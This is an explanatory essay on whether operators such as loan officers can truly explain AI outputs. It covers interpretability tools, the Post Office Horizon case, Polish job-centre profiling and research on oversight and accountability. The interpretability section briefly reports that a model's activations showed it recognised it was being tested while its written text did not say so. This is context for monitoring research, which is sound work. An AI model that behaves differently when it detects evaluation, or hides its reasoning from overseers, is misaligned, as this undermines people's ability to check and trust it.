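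A bank could use the idea of arguing both sides by having its model write the best case against each "high risk" label. One argument might be that both missed payments fell in the month the applicant changed banks. Unlike the exam candidates, the officer could check this in a file. But arguments written after the label, whether for or against it, still do not show what caused it.

### Reading the activity inside a model

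Some newer tools examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on its own explanation. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. These contain information that may never appear in the model's written output, but a person cannot read them directly.

One tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, picks out words for the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. To build it, researchers calculate how small changes in the activations would affect what comes later in the model, then average the results over a large amount of text. This gives them a fixed rule for turning activations into words. If someone asks the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the lens might show "Texas" before the model writes "Austin".

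Some parts of the text add noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, that groups similar activations, largely discards the groups that give poor readings and filters out misleading words. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work a colleague presents at a lab meeting.

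*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which produces whole sentences. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second rebuilds the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. Leaving something important out of the description makes the rebuilt activations less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions.

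But this training does not directly reward truth. A description could help the second copy and still contain a false detail, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested but its text did not mention this.

Both tools need access to the model's activations, which companies do not normally give to people who use a model through a website. The researchers have released code for use with open-weight models, and the J++ lens has a public demonstration. A specialist at a bank that runs its own open-weight model could therefore try the tools, but an officer using a commercial chatbot could not.

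Even specialists have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from that goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more.

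In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many AI monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

A tool can be good enough for monitoring a model but not for explaining its decision in a letter to an applicant. A specialist can investigate a monitor's false alarm and dismiss it. But if an officer relies on a wrong reading of the model and tells an applicant that it refused her because of her job, she may spend months trying to fix something that had no effect on the decision.

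### Before a reading goes into a letter

Suppose the bank's specialist examines a refusal and the tool produces the description "a woman who may soon stop working". This is realistic, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool reveals traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer them from the text. The officer should neither ignore the description nor repeat it to the applicant as the reason for the refusal.

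The reading is evidence that the model represented the applicant's gender, but not that this affected the label. To test whether it did, the bank could change only the details that reveal her gender, then run the model many times on both the original and the altered file, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the original file produced "high risk" in 70 of 100 runs and the altered file in 40, the changed details clearly affected the label, and this may be a case of discrimination. If the figures were 70 and 69, the test would provide no evidence that the details had an effect.

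The bank would also need to know how often the tool is wrong on files like this one. It could measure this by planting hints, such as an irrelevant note that changes the label, and counting how often the tool detects them. It should also add notes that don't change the label and count false alarms. The results would apply only to the version of the model that the bank tested, so an update from the provider could outdate them.

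In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would rather have experts verify an AI system's outputs than explain them afterwards. They argue that an explanation that fully matched a black-box model would make the model transparent, so any separate explanation must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their argument goes too far if it means nobody can say anything reliable about such a model. Once somebody has tested a statement about one factor, it can be reliable even though it doesn't reproduce the whole model.

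For example, the bank's specialists could remove the two missed payments from the applicant's file and run the model on it 100 times. If the model labeled the edited file "low risk" in 95 of those runs, after labeling the original "high risk" in nearly all runs, the officer could tell the applicant about that result. The officer would be relying on the specialists' test and would not need to trust the model's own explanation.

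## Do explanation duties create false assurance?

A duty to explain may create false assurance, which is confidence that a safeguard works when it does not. If a bank's specialists have tested what changes the label an AI system assigns, the bank can give a loan applicant a reason it has grounds to believe. Another bank may have its loan officer copy a reason from the screen. The two banks can send identical letters, so neither the applicant nor a regulator can tell from reading one whether anyone checked the reason.

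### Who might be misled

The officer might mistake a fluent explanation for understanding. In the zipper experiments, people usually became less confident that they understood the device after trying to explain it from scratch. An officer whose software drafts the letter never has to try, and after sending fifty such letters may feel familiar with the reasons in them.

The applicant sees a specific reason above an employee's name, and may conclude that this person examined the file and could have decided otherwise. The bank's managers may treat the officer's signature as proof that the officer checked the decision. A regulator may accept that people are in control because the bank can name an employee who is responsible.

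The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a similar problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Organisations that use automated systems and the people affected by those systems may both assume that human operators will catch any errors. Organisations may then test their systems less thoroughly.

Most of the evidence concerns human oversight, in which a person monitors a system's outputs and can reject them. An operator may have to explain an output without having the power to overrule it, so findings about oversight apply to explanation duties only by inference. They are still relevant because both depend on a person knowing a system well enough to notice a mistake, even though they did not build it.

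### Shortfalls at the Post Office

The best-known British case of people having to answer for a computer's output involved Horizon, accounting software that the Post Office brought into its branches from 1999. Fujitsu supplied it, and it did not use AI. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches as independent businesses, counted their cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much they should have. If they had less, the Post Office generally expected them to make up the difference.

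Horizon could get the figure wrong. In one fault, a branch worker recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen failed to close, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. After four entries, Horizon showed that the branch had received £32,000, leaving a shortfall of £24,000. Counting the cash again would confirm the shortfall without revealing its cause.

Sub-postmasters also had to declare their accounts correct at the end of each trading period before the branch could start the next. Some signed figures they knew did not match the cash, because they could not explain the shortfall or afford to cover it. Prosecutors then charged them with false accounting.

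About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Some went to prison. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that at least 59 people contemplated suicide and that the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 took their own lives because of what happened to them. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair said that 9,100 people had by then received over £1.2 billion in compensation.

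About 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in the Horizon software could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that its original version was "not remotely robust". The software did not alert sub-postmasters to its faults, so they depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu to investigate. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

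The inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults but "maintained the fiction" that its figures could always be trusted (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

Many sub-postmasters knew that something was wrong and telephoned the helpline about it. The risk of false assurance was greater for people further from the branch, such as managers and courts. They could see a signed declaration and assume that somebody in the branch had verified the figures, when the sub-postmaster had been able to verify only the cash. If a sub-postmaster could not explain a shortfall, the Post Office could treat that as a sign of carelessness or theft.

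The Post Office Horizon case shows how an operator's inability to explain an output can count against the operator instead of prompting questions about the output. But it is limited evidence about explanation duties, because the Post Office asked sub-postmasters to account for money, not to explain software, and the prosecutions also depended on managers defending a system they had reason to doubt.

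### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made Horizon harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales.

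Courts have since applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless there is evidence that it was not. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, quotes the Law Commission's version, that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". The Commission meant this to include computers. A sub-postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing the evidence of bugs.

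Bringing back section 69 would put the burden on the party that has the records, but it would not guarantee a real check. In *R v Shephard*, a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. It held that the witness had to be familiar with the computer's operation but did not have to be a computer expert. That standard may have been sensible for a till, but if a court applied it to a credit model, a loan officer could testify that the system had been running normally, which would be true even if the model were systematically wrong about self-employed applicants.

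The presumption remains despite several attempts to change it. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed reinstating section 69, but withdrew the amendment after a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The government preferred to change the rules of court, and peers complained in March that this would leave the presumption in place. Parallel Parliament also records Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who had supported the amendment, asking how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system.

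In May the committee that writes the rules approved a draft on hearsay evidence for ministers to discuss with those peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members had discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The concern is reasonable, since phone records, card payments and police video all come from computers. The committee left the hearsay rules unchanged when it made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) in June, so the presumption remained.

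### Polish job centres

The operators of Poland's system for profiling the unemployed were closer to the loan officer's position, because they had formal power to reject its output. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used an algorithm to sort people into three categories from data such as age, education and work history. The category affected what help people could get, and those in the third were eligible for much less. An adviser interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the category the algorithm assigned.

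*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Polish civil liberties group Panoptykon Foundation, found that advisers changed the category chosen by the algorithm in 0.58% of cases. This low rate does not by itself prove that advisers were failing to check, because an accurate system would need few corrections. But if the algorithm had put 5% of people in the wrong category, advisers would have corrected only about one mistake in nine, even if every change they made was right.

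The official rate could also understate how often advisers intervened. An adviser who disagreed with a category could have changed it by entering a different answer, which would not have counted as an override.

EDPS lists several reasons why advisers rarely used their power to change a category. They had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to make a change. The way the system presented its results made it hard to judge whether they suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Niklas and colleagues add that advisers tended to regard the computer's choice as objective.

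Only some of these problems involve understanding. A clear explanation of each category might have helped an adviser spot a mistake, but it would not have given them more time or persuaded a manager to allow a change of category. A duty to explain the category to the jobseeker could even have made matters look better than they were, because an adviser could truthfully have written "I reviewed your category and was free to change it" in an office where changing it would have led to trouble.

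Poland abolished the system in 2019. Its Constitutional Tribunal had already ruled that an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified what data the job centres could use for profiling.

### Policies that rely on a human

Other governments have also relied on staff to correct algorithms, as Poland did. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

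Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An organisation can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The documents suggest that meaningful involvement requires overseers to understand how the algorithm works, often with the help of explanations, but Green cites experiments in which explanations did not improve people's use of predictions.

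Green concludes from this that oversight policies provide "a false sense of security" and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. One example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Worried about errors and bias, the court required a list of warnings to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

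That reasoning depends on knowing what part the output played in a decision, which Article 86 of the EU AI Act will also require banks to explain. People can often report an obvious influence but may misjudge how much it mattered. If a court accepts the decision-maker's account without further evidence, the decision may appear more independent of the software than it was.

Green's survey establishes what the policies require, and the experiments he cites show that oversight often fails. But he did not measure whether these policies made policymakers or the public feel more secure. He offers false assurance as the reason governments keep adopting them. That is plausible, but governments might also adopt them to save money or avoid criticism, knowing they do little.

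Oversight also works in some places. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a score that estimates the risk to the child. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, much as the German bank adviser knew about the customer's severance pay. Green acknowledges this result but thinks the evidence against oversight outweighs it.

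### Explanations that reassure

EDPS warns that better explanations may not help operators catch more mistakes. It argues that explanation tools mostly clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal its weaknesses. A person who reads one clear explanation after another can develop "a false sense of confidence" in the system, and a coherent explanation may make a biased model look legitimate.

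A loan officer could face this with the applicant who has just returned from ten years abroad. The tool might correctly list a short credit history as the main reason for the label. But the list does not show that the model was trained on few such applicants and may be unreliable for them, which the officer needs to know. A tidier list may make the officer less likely to ask whether the model is reliable for this applicant.

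The antidepressant study that EDPS cites to support the warning shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but it doesn't show that they created false confidence. Better evidence for that part of the warning comes from the experiments in which people rated their understanding of a model higher after seeing a chart and then did poorly on a test.

Another study that EDPS describes tested whether professionals would correct an unfair system. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, and held interviews and workshops. Some participants decided without AI, while others received recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their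 employer's interests ahead of fairness.

The participants do such work, so the result is more relevant to banks than most experiments with online volunteers. However, the study did not test a duty to explain, which might have made participants think harder. Even careful officers are also likely to miss discrimination that isn't visible in any one file. If a model refuses 30% of men and 45% of equally creditworthy women, an officer who handles 20 applications a week will struggle to notice the difference. Each letter could give a true reason for the refusal while the bank treated women unfairly overall.

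### When the operator takes the blame

A duty that operators cannot fulfil may harm the operators too. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having limited control over it, and so protects the system and the organisations behind it.

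One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and reactor coolant escaped. Operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on operator error. The operators did make mistakes, but designers had given them a panel that was easy to misread.

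Green describes a newer example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that the investigation had failed, not the software. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

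An explanation duty could make this kind of blame easier to assign. A loan officer who writes "I considered your application and refused it because of two missed payments" has described the decision as their own. If the bank later finds that the label depended on the applicant's sex, it has a document signed by the officer that gives a different reason. This is an inference from cases about oversight, since neither Three Mile Island nor Detroit involved a duty to explain an output to the person affected.

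Blaming an operator is sometimes fair. The Detroit detective could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, and the lawyer Steven Schwartz could have looked up the cases ChatGPT gave him. Blame is hard to justify when the operator had no practical way to find the error. The lending laws reduce the risk of unfair blame by placing the duty to explain on the bank, but they do not stop the bank from disciplining the officer who signed the letter.

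### Having to answer for a decision

There is good evidence on the other side, some of it closer to explanation duties than the research on oversight is. People who expect to answer for a decision may check a machine's output more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* with students using a flight simulator. The students had help from a computer aid that sometimes missed a problem or recommended the wrong action, and they could detect these errors by checking more reliable instruments.

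Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. The experiment supports the idea behind an explanation duty, since these students had a reason to look at the instruments but no extra training in how the aid worked. A loan officer who expects to defend a refusal might likewise compare the missed payments on the screen with the bank statements. But the officer cannot check whether the applicant would really default, so extra care can catch a wrong input more easily than a wrong prediction.

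Professionals may react differently from students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable did not reduce their errors. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible might have made them more careful, or it might be more common among pilots who are already careful.

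In the same experiment, the computer gave a false alarm about an engine fire. When pilots later explained why they had shut down the engine, many remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Their explanations were sincere but made the decision seem better justified than it was. A loan officer could make the same kind of mistake in a letter, for example by citing a concern about the applicant's job that the officer falsely remembers having before seeing the label.

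Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under certain conditions. The loan officer's letter meets some of them better than others:

| Condition for careful thinking | The loan officer's letter |
|---|---|
| People know before forming an opinion that they must answer for it | Met, if the officer knows that every refusal needs a letter |
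| They do not know what their audience thinks | Doubtful, if managers clearly want staff to follow the label |
| The audience cares about accuracy | Depends on whether the bank rewards accuracy or speed |
| The audience cares about how they decided, more than about the result | Unlikely for the applicant, who mainly wants the loan |
| The audience is reasonably well informed | The applicant knows their own finances but not the model |
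| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | Met |

The conditions matter because people respond to accountability in several ways. If they know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to move towards that view, which takes less thought. An officer whose manager trusts the model will find it easiest to trust the model too. People who learn only afterwards that they must justify a decision tend to defend it, so if a bank asks for reasons only when an applicant complains, the officer may defend the refusal more strongly instead of reconsidering it.

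Accountability can also make people attend to too much. In some of the experiments Lerner and Tetlock review, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details as well as relevant ones. An officer who wants to write a thorough letter might start counting a harmless gap in employment against the applicant because it is another reason to list.

Poland's job centres met few of the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock recommend for accountability. Some advisers knew what their managers wanted, and the managers worried about how many changes the office made rather than whether each category was right. The advisers' failure to intervene is therefore poor evidence that accountability does not work.

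### Keeping a system out, or giving people something to dispute

A duty to explain can also do good before any operator writes an explanation, by making some systems too risky to use. Houston's school district rated teachers with a company's secret statistical software, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

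This is direct evidence that a legal demand for openness can restrict an opaque system. However, the teachers relied on their constitutional right to a fair procedure, and the demand fell on the district. Nobody expected a head teacher to explain the software. If a paragraph from the head teacher about each score had satisfied the law, the district could have provided that and kept using the system.

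Similarly, under US lending law, a lender cannot excuse vague reasons for a decision by pointing to the complexity of its model. A lender that takes this duty seriously may choose a scorecard over a neural network, but one that does not can buy software that attaches four plausible reasons to any output, and the duty then rules out no model. Which course lenders take depends a good deal on whether regulators test whether the reasons are accurate or only check that the letters to applicants include some.

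Even a poor explanation may help the affected person if it shows where to inquire further, as one lawyer in the study of GDPR explanations pointed out. CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, had a good credit score on paper, and that contradiction gave her something to pursue in court. Polish jobseekers, by contrast, had no formal way to appeal their category.

But a wrong reason can lead an applicant to fix the wrong problem. Suppose the letter cites missed payments when the label really depended on a recent job change. The applicant spends two months getting the payment record corrected, applies again and receives the same label. The complaint could still expose the faulty explanation if someone at the bank reruns the model with the corrected record and asks why the result hasn't changed. If the bank only sends the same letter with a new reason, the applicant is no better off,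 even though the bank's files will show two explanations of the decision.

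## What explanation duty could an ordinary operator fulfil?

A loan officer can check a payslip and describe what part the label played in a refusal, but cannot find out alone what caused the label or how often it is wrong. A workable duty would require the officer to explain only what the officer can know, and require the provider and the bank to explain the rest. Several proposals would help, but the evidence for them is thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that research on people overseeing AI is disconnected from practice and consists mostly of conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

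### Dividing the duty

Each party could explain what it is in the best position to find out.

| Who explains | What they explain | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | What the label means, what produced it in this case and where the model is unreliable | Access to the model and its test results |
| Deployer (the bank) | Why it uses the model, how often the label is wrong and why it refuses people who receive it | Records of its own past loans |
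| Operator (the officer) | The facts of the case, what they checked and what part the label played | The applicant's file and notes made at the time |

The EU AI Act already covers part of this duty. Article 13 requires the provider to inform the deployer about the system, and Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the decision to the affected person. The bank, as deployer, has to supply the error rate, because the provider's figure may not hold for the bank's applicants. A bank that built its own model would have both the provider's and the deployer's duties.

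Suppose the loan officer has only a SHAP chart. The letter might read:

> We refused your application because our system rated you "high risk". The main factors were your payment history (22 points), your short credit history (12 points) and your income (8 points). You can improve your rating by improving these factors.

The chart supports the second sentence but not the third, because the points do not show what would happen if a factor changed. The applicant also has no specific fact to dispute. With a divided duty, the provider, the bank and the officer would each supply a paragraph:

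> Our scoring system estimates whether an applicant will default within two years. It labelled you "high risk". If you had not missed payments in March and April, and nothing else had changed, the label would have been "low risk". We have not tested what would happen if other details changed too. The system is less reliable for people who have recently lived abroad, but your file does not suggest that you have. We use this label because people who receive it default more often than other applicants, though we estimate that about half of them would repay. We refuse them because a default costs us much more than we earn from a repaid loan. I checked your bank statements, and they show both missed payments. Our policy does not let me approve a loan with this label. If our records are wrong, or the system left out something important, you can write to our senior risk analyst, who can change the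 decision.

The officer could write the last paragraph without any training in machine learning. The applicant has two dated payments to check and knows who can reverse the refusal.

The second letter is harder for the bank to send. A computer can rerun the model without the missed payments, but estimating how many refused applicants would have repaid takes much more work. The bank also has to admit that it turns away people who would repay. And if the label determines the outcome, as the letter implies, the applicant may have rights under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which gives the bank a reason to prefer vaguer wording.

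### Explanation cards

The provider's paragraph has to state how far the explanation can be trusted. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose would do this. Each card gives an explanation together with the conclusions a reader may and may not draw from it. Because the provider can test the model, it works out these conclusions in advance, and the reader no longer has to know the weaknesses of the explanation method.

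Their example loan card uses old South German credit records, with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM). The model has refused an applicant who has no savings.

| What the card states | What the applicant can conclude |
|---|---|
| Open a savings account and save 100 DM | This change would lead to approval if nothing else changed |
| The advice holds for savings above 100 DM, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account | Saving more than 100 DM will do no harm |
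| Housing and other loans do not affect the prediction | Moving house will not undo the advice |
| A change in other details, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision | Someone who changes jobs before reapplying cannot rely on the advice |
| Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM saved, get the same refusal and the same advice | A friend in the same position can use the advice too |

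An ordinary counterfactual explanation would have contained only the first row. The condition about the checking account could matter a lot, because someone opening a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same visit.

The limits on this card were easy to calculate because the model was a single decision tree. A program finds which group of approved applicants this applicant would join after the suggested change, then reads off the answers that lead to that group. The tree will approve the loan as long as the applicant's answers stay within those limits. A forest of 100 trees has no single path to read off, so the provider would need another method and might find that the advice holds only within a very narrow range, which the card would at least disclose.

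The cards use a different check for SHAP charts. In a medical example, the program takes the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, varies each one's age and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the chart mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are far apart, the doctor learns that the chart does not show how age affects the prediction.

Günther and colleagues prove that adding such limits can make an otherwise uninformative explanation informative, in their technical sense. They have not tested whether people understand the cards. The loan card could mislead an applicant. It guarantees approval only for people without a checking account, which an applicant could easily take as a warning never to open one, but the tree might also approve some people who have one. The guarantee covers only the current model, so it may not hold if the bank retrains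 the model before the applicant reapplies.

### Correcting a misreading in conversation

There is better evidence that people can use a chatbot to learn the limits of an explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about three explanations of a credit decision. The explanations were a chart of each factor's contribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the applicant's score would change as a single factor varied.

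The interviewees generally understood what each explanation showed. When they needed information it did not show, they tended to invent a rule. Seven of the nine, for example, assumed that the factors in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, and some people took one explanation as confirmation that they had read another correctly. A chatbot that answered their questions with a more suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told them why the first explanation could not answer the question.

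The researchers therefore built a chatbot that does. If someone looking at a curve asks which factor mattered most, the chatbot replies that the curve shows the effect of changing one factor, not how much each factor contributed. It then displays the contribution chart. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary software calculates the explanations, which makes invented figures less likely.

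In an online experiment, 316 people studied either contribution charts or curves for two applicants. Some had only a short note about what the explanation showed. Others had to ask a chatbot at least five questions about each applicant. One version of the chatbot only pointed out what the explanation could not show, while the full version also supplied a suitable alternative. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave it.

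| Help during the study period | Contribution chart | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied an alternative | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. The chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study than the other groups, so extra time may account for some of their advantage. It probably does not explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took about the same time.

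A bank could use such a chatbot to train its officers. Participants in the experiment spent only about seven minutes with the full version. But they were mostly lay people with little knowledge of AI, not loan officers. They also took the test immediately afterwards, so the benefit might fade. Even with the full chatbot, participants wrongly drew a conclusion from the explanation more than a third of the time.

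### Testing the officer

A bank that wants to know whether its officers understand the system could test them instead of asking them:

1. The officer reads a set of old files with the labels hidden and predicts each label.
2. The officer reads a second set with the labels and reasons visible. The bank has planted errors in some of these files, such as an income that does not match the payslips.
3. The officer marks each file as sound or doubtful.
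4. The bank shows the officer which predictions were wrong, which errors they missed and, for loans it approved, whether the borrower repaid.

The planted errors matter because people can feel sure of an output they have not properly checked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was either correct, visibly wrong or hiding a defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

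*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on AI in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, planting a single known error, and comparing a neutral request with an explicit request to look for mistakes. The comparison would also be useful in a bank, since officers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they usually do.

The bank also has to count false alarms, because an officer who marks every file as doubtful will catch every error. And it needs to plant enough errors that a high score is unlikely to be luck. An officer who normally catches half of all errors has about a 19% chance of catching at least four out of five, but less than a 1% chance of catching at least 16 out of 20.

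Showing officers their results should make them less overconfident, as it did for lay people who saw how poorly they had predicted a loan model's outputs. It would be more useful if it also improved their decisions. Doing this would mainly require staff time. The main objection is that a bank could use a low score to blame an officer for a badly designed system. If most officers miss the same error, the bank should change the system or the job.

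### Trials of human oversight

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed that the EU test whether human oversight works for every high-risk use of AI. An article in *The Parliament Magazine* went further and called for the AI Act to require randomised trials as part of the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The article argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if people could not prevent its biases. The Act as adopted does not require such trials.

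Walter also recommended giving decision-makers feedback on their past decisions, based on an experiment reported most recently in *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025). Online participants had a minute to guess how many dots were in a picture, which contained between 942 and 3,084. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their guess. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up to the whole picture. Since the dots were denser in the centre, its estimates were much too low.

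The main comparison involved 1,263 people, who each played 16 rounds.

| Help given | Reliance on the algorithm, compared with no help | Accuracy, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of how the algorithm worked | Lower | No better, and possibly worse |
| Correct answer after each round | Lower, but the smallest drop | Better |
| Both | Lowest | No significant difference |

The explanation seems to have helped people recognise that the estimates were wrong, but not find better ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), reported that explanations markedly worsened performance. The 2025 version is more cautious because most of that effect disappeared when the researchers left out implausibly low guesses.

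The correct answers may have helped for a reason that does not apply to lending. Someone who knew the last picture contained 2,000 dots could start from that number and adjust it for the next picture, without learning anything about the algorithm. The results from another 302 people are more encouraging. They received both kinds of help and saw pictures that alternated between ones the algorithm estimated well and ones it estimated badly, and they followed its estimates more closely when the estimates were good.

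A loan officer can get such feedback only on approved loans, and those borrowers may differ from the people the bank refuses.

The provider's trial could also be misleading. Officers might catch most errors in a quiet room but few at a branch with a long queue and a manager who dislikes exceptions. The Polish job centres had problems of this kind, which no test of the software alone would have revealed. The bank would therefore have to repeat the trial under its own working conditions, which could be expensive for a small lender.

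### "I cannot explain this"

An officer who does not understand a label currently has a strong incentive to send the letter anyway. EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences, especially if its recommendation later proves correct. Banks could let an officer answer "I cannot explain this" and pass the case to someone who can investigate it.

German lenders already have a similar process, in which a yellow light sends an application to a risk analyst. The difference is that the officer, not the software, would decide which cases to refer. The officer might refer an applicant whose label seems inconsistent with the file or whose listed reasons make no sense.

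Software can make some referrals too. EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that should alert a person when someone's declared income conflicts with income records. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a system outputs a set of possible answers that has a known minimum chance of including the right one. If the set contains only "high risk", the system proceeds, but if it also contains "low risk", a person decides. But EDPS warns that systems often cannot detect when a case is beyond their abilities. The method's guarantee also depends on new cases resembling those used to set it up, so it may fail for the unusual applicants who most need a referral.

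Operators must be able to refer cases without being penalised, in practice as well as on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system should not harm anyone's career where staff are measured by how many cases they handle, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. The same reasoning applies to referrals. If an officer has to process 20 applications a week and referred cases don't count towards that total, the officer will refer very few.

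The main burden is on the analysts' time. If a bank handles 1,000 applications a week, officers refer 10% of them and each referral takes half an hour, the analysts need 50 hours a week. Some officers might also refer every difficult case to avoid responsibility. To discourage this, the bank could require officers to write a sentence on what they checked and could not explain, and use the planted errors to test whether they refer the right files.

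The bank would still have a duty to the applicant even if the officer were allowed to say "I cannot explain this." If the analyst cannot explain the label either, the bank should reconsider the application without it.

### Justifying the system first

All these measures assume that the bank should be using the model. Green proposes a two-stage process in which government agencies would have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it.

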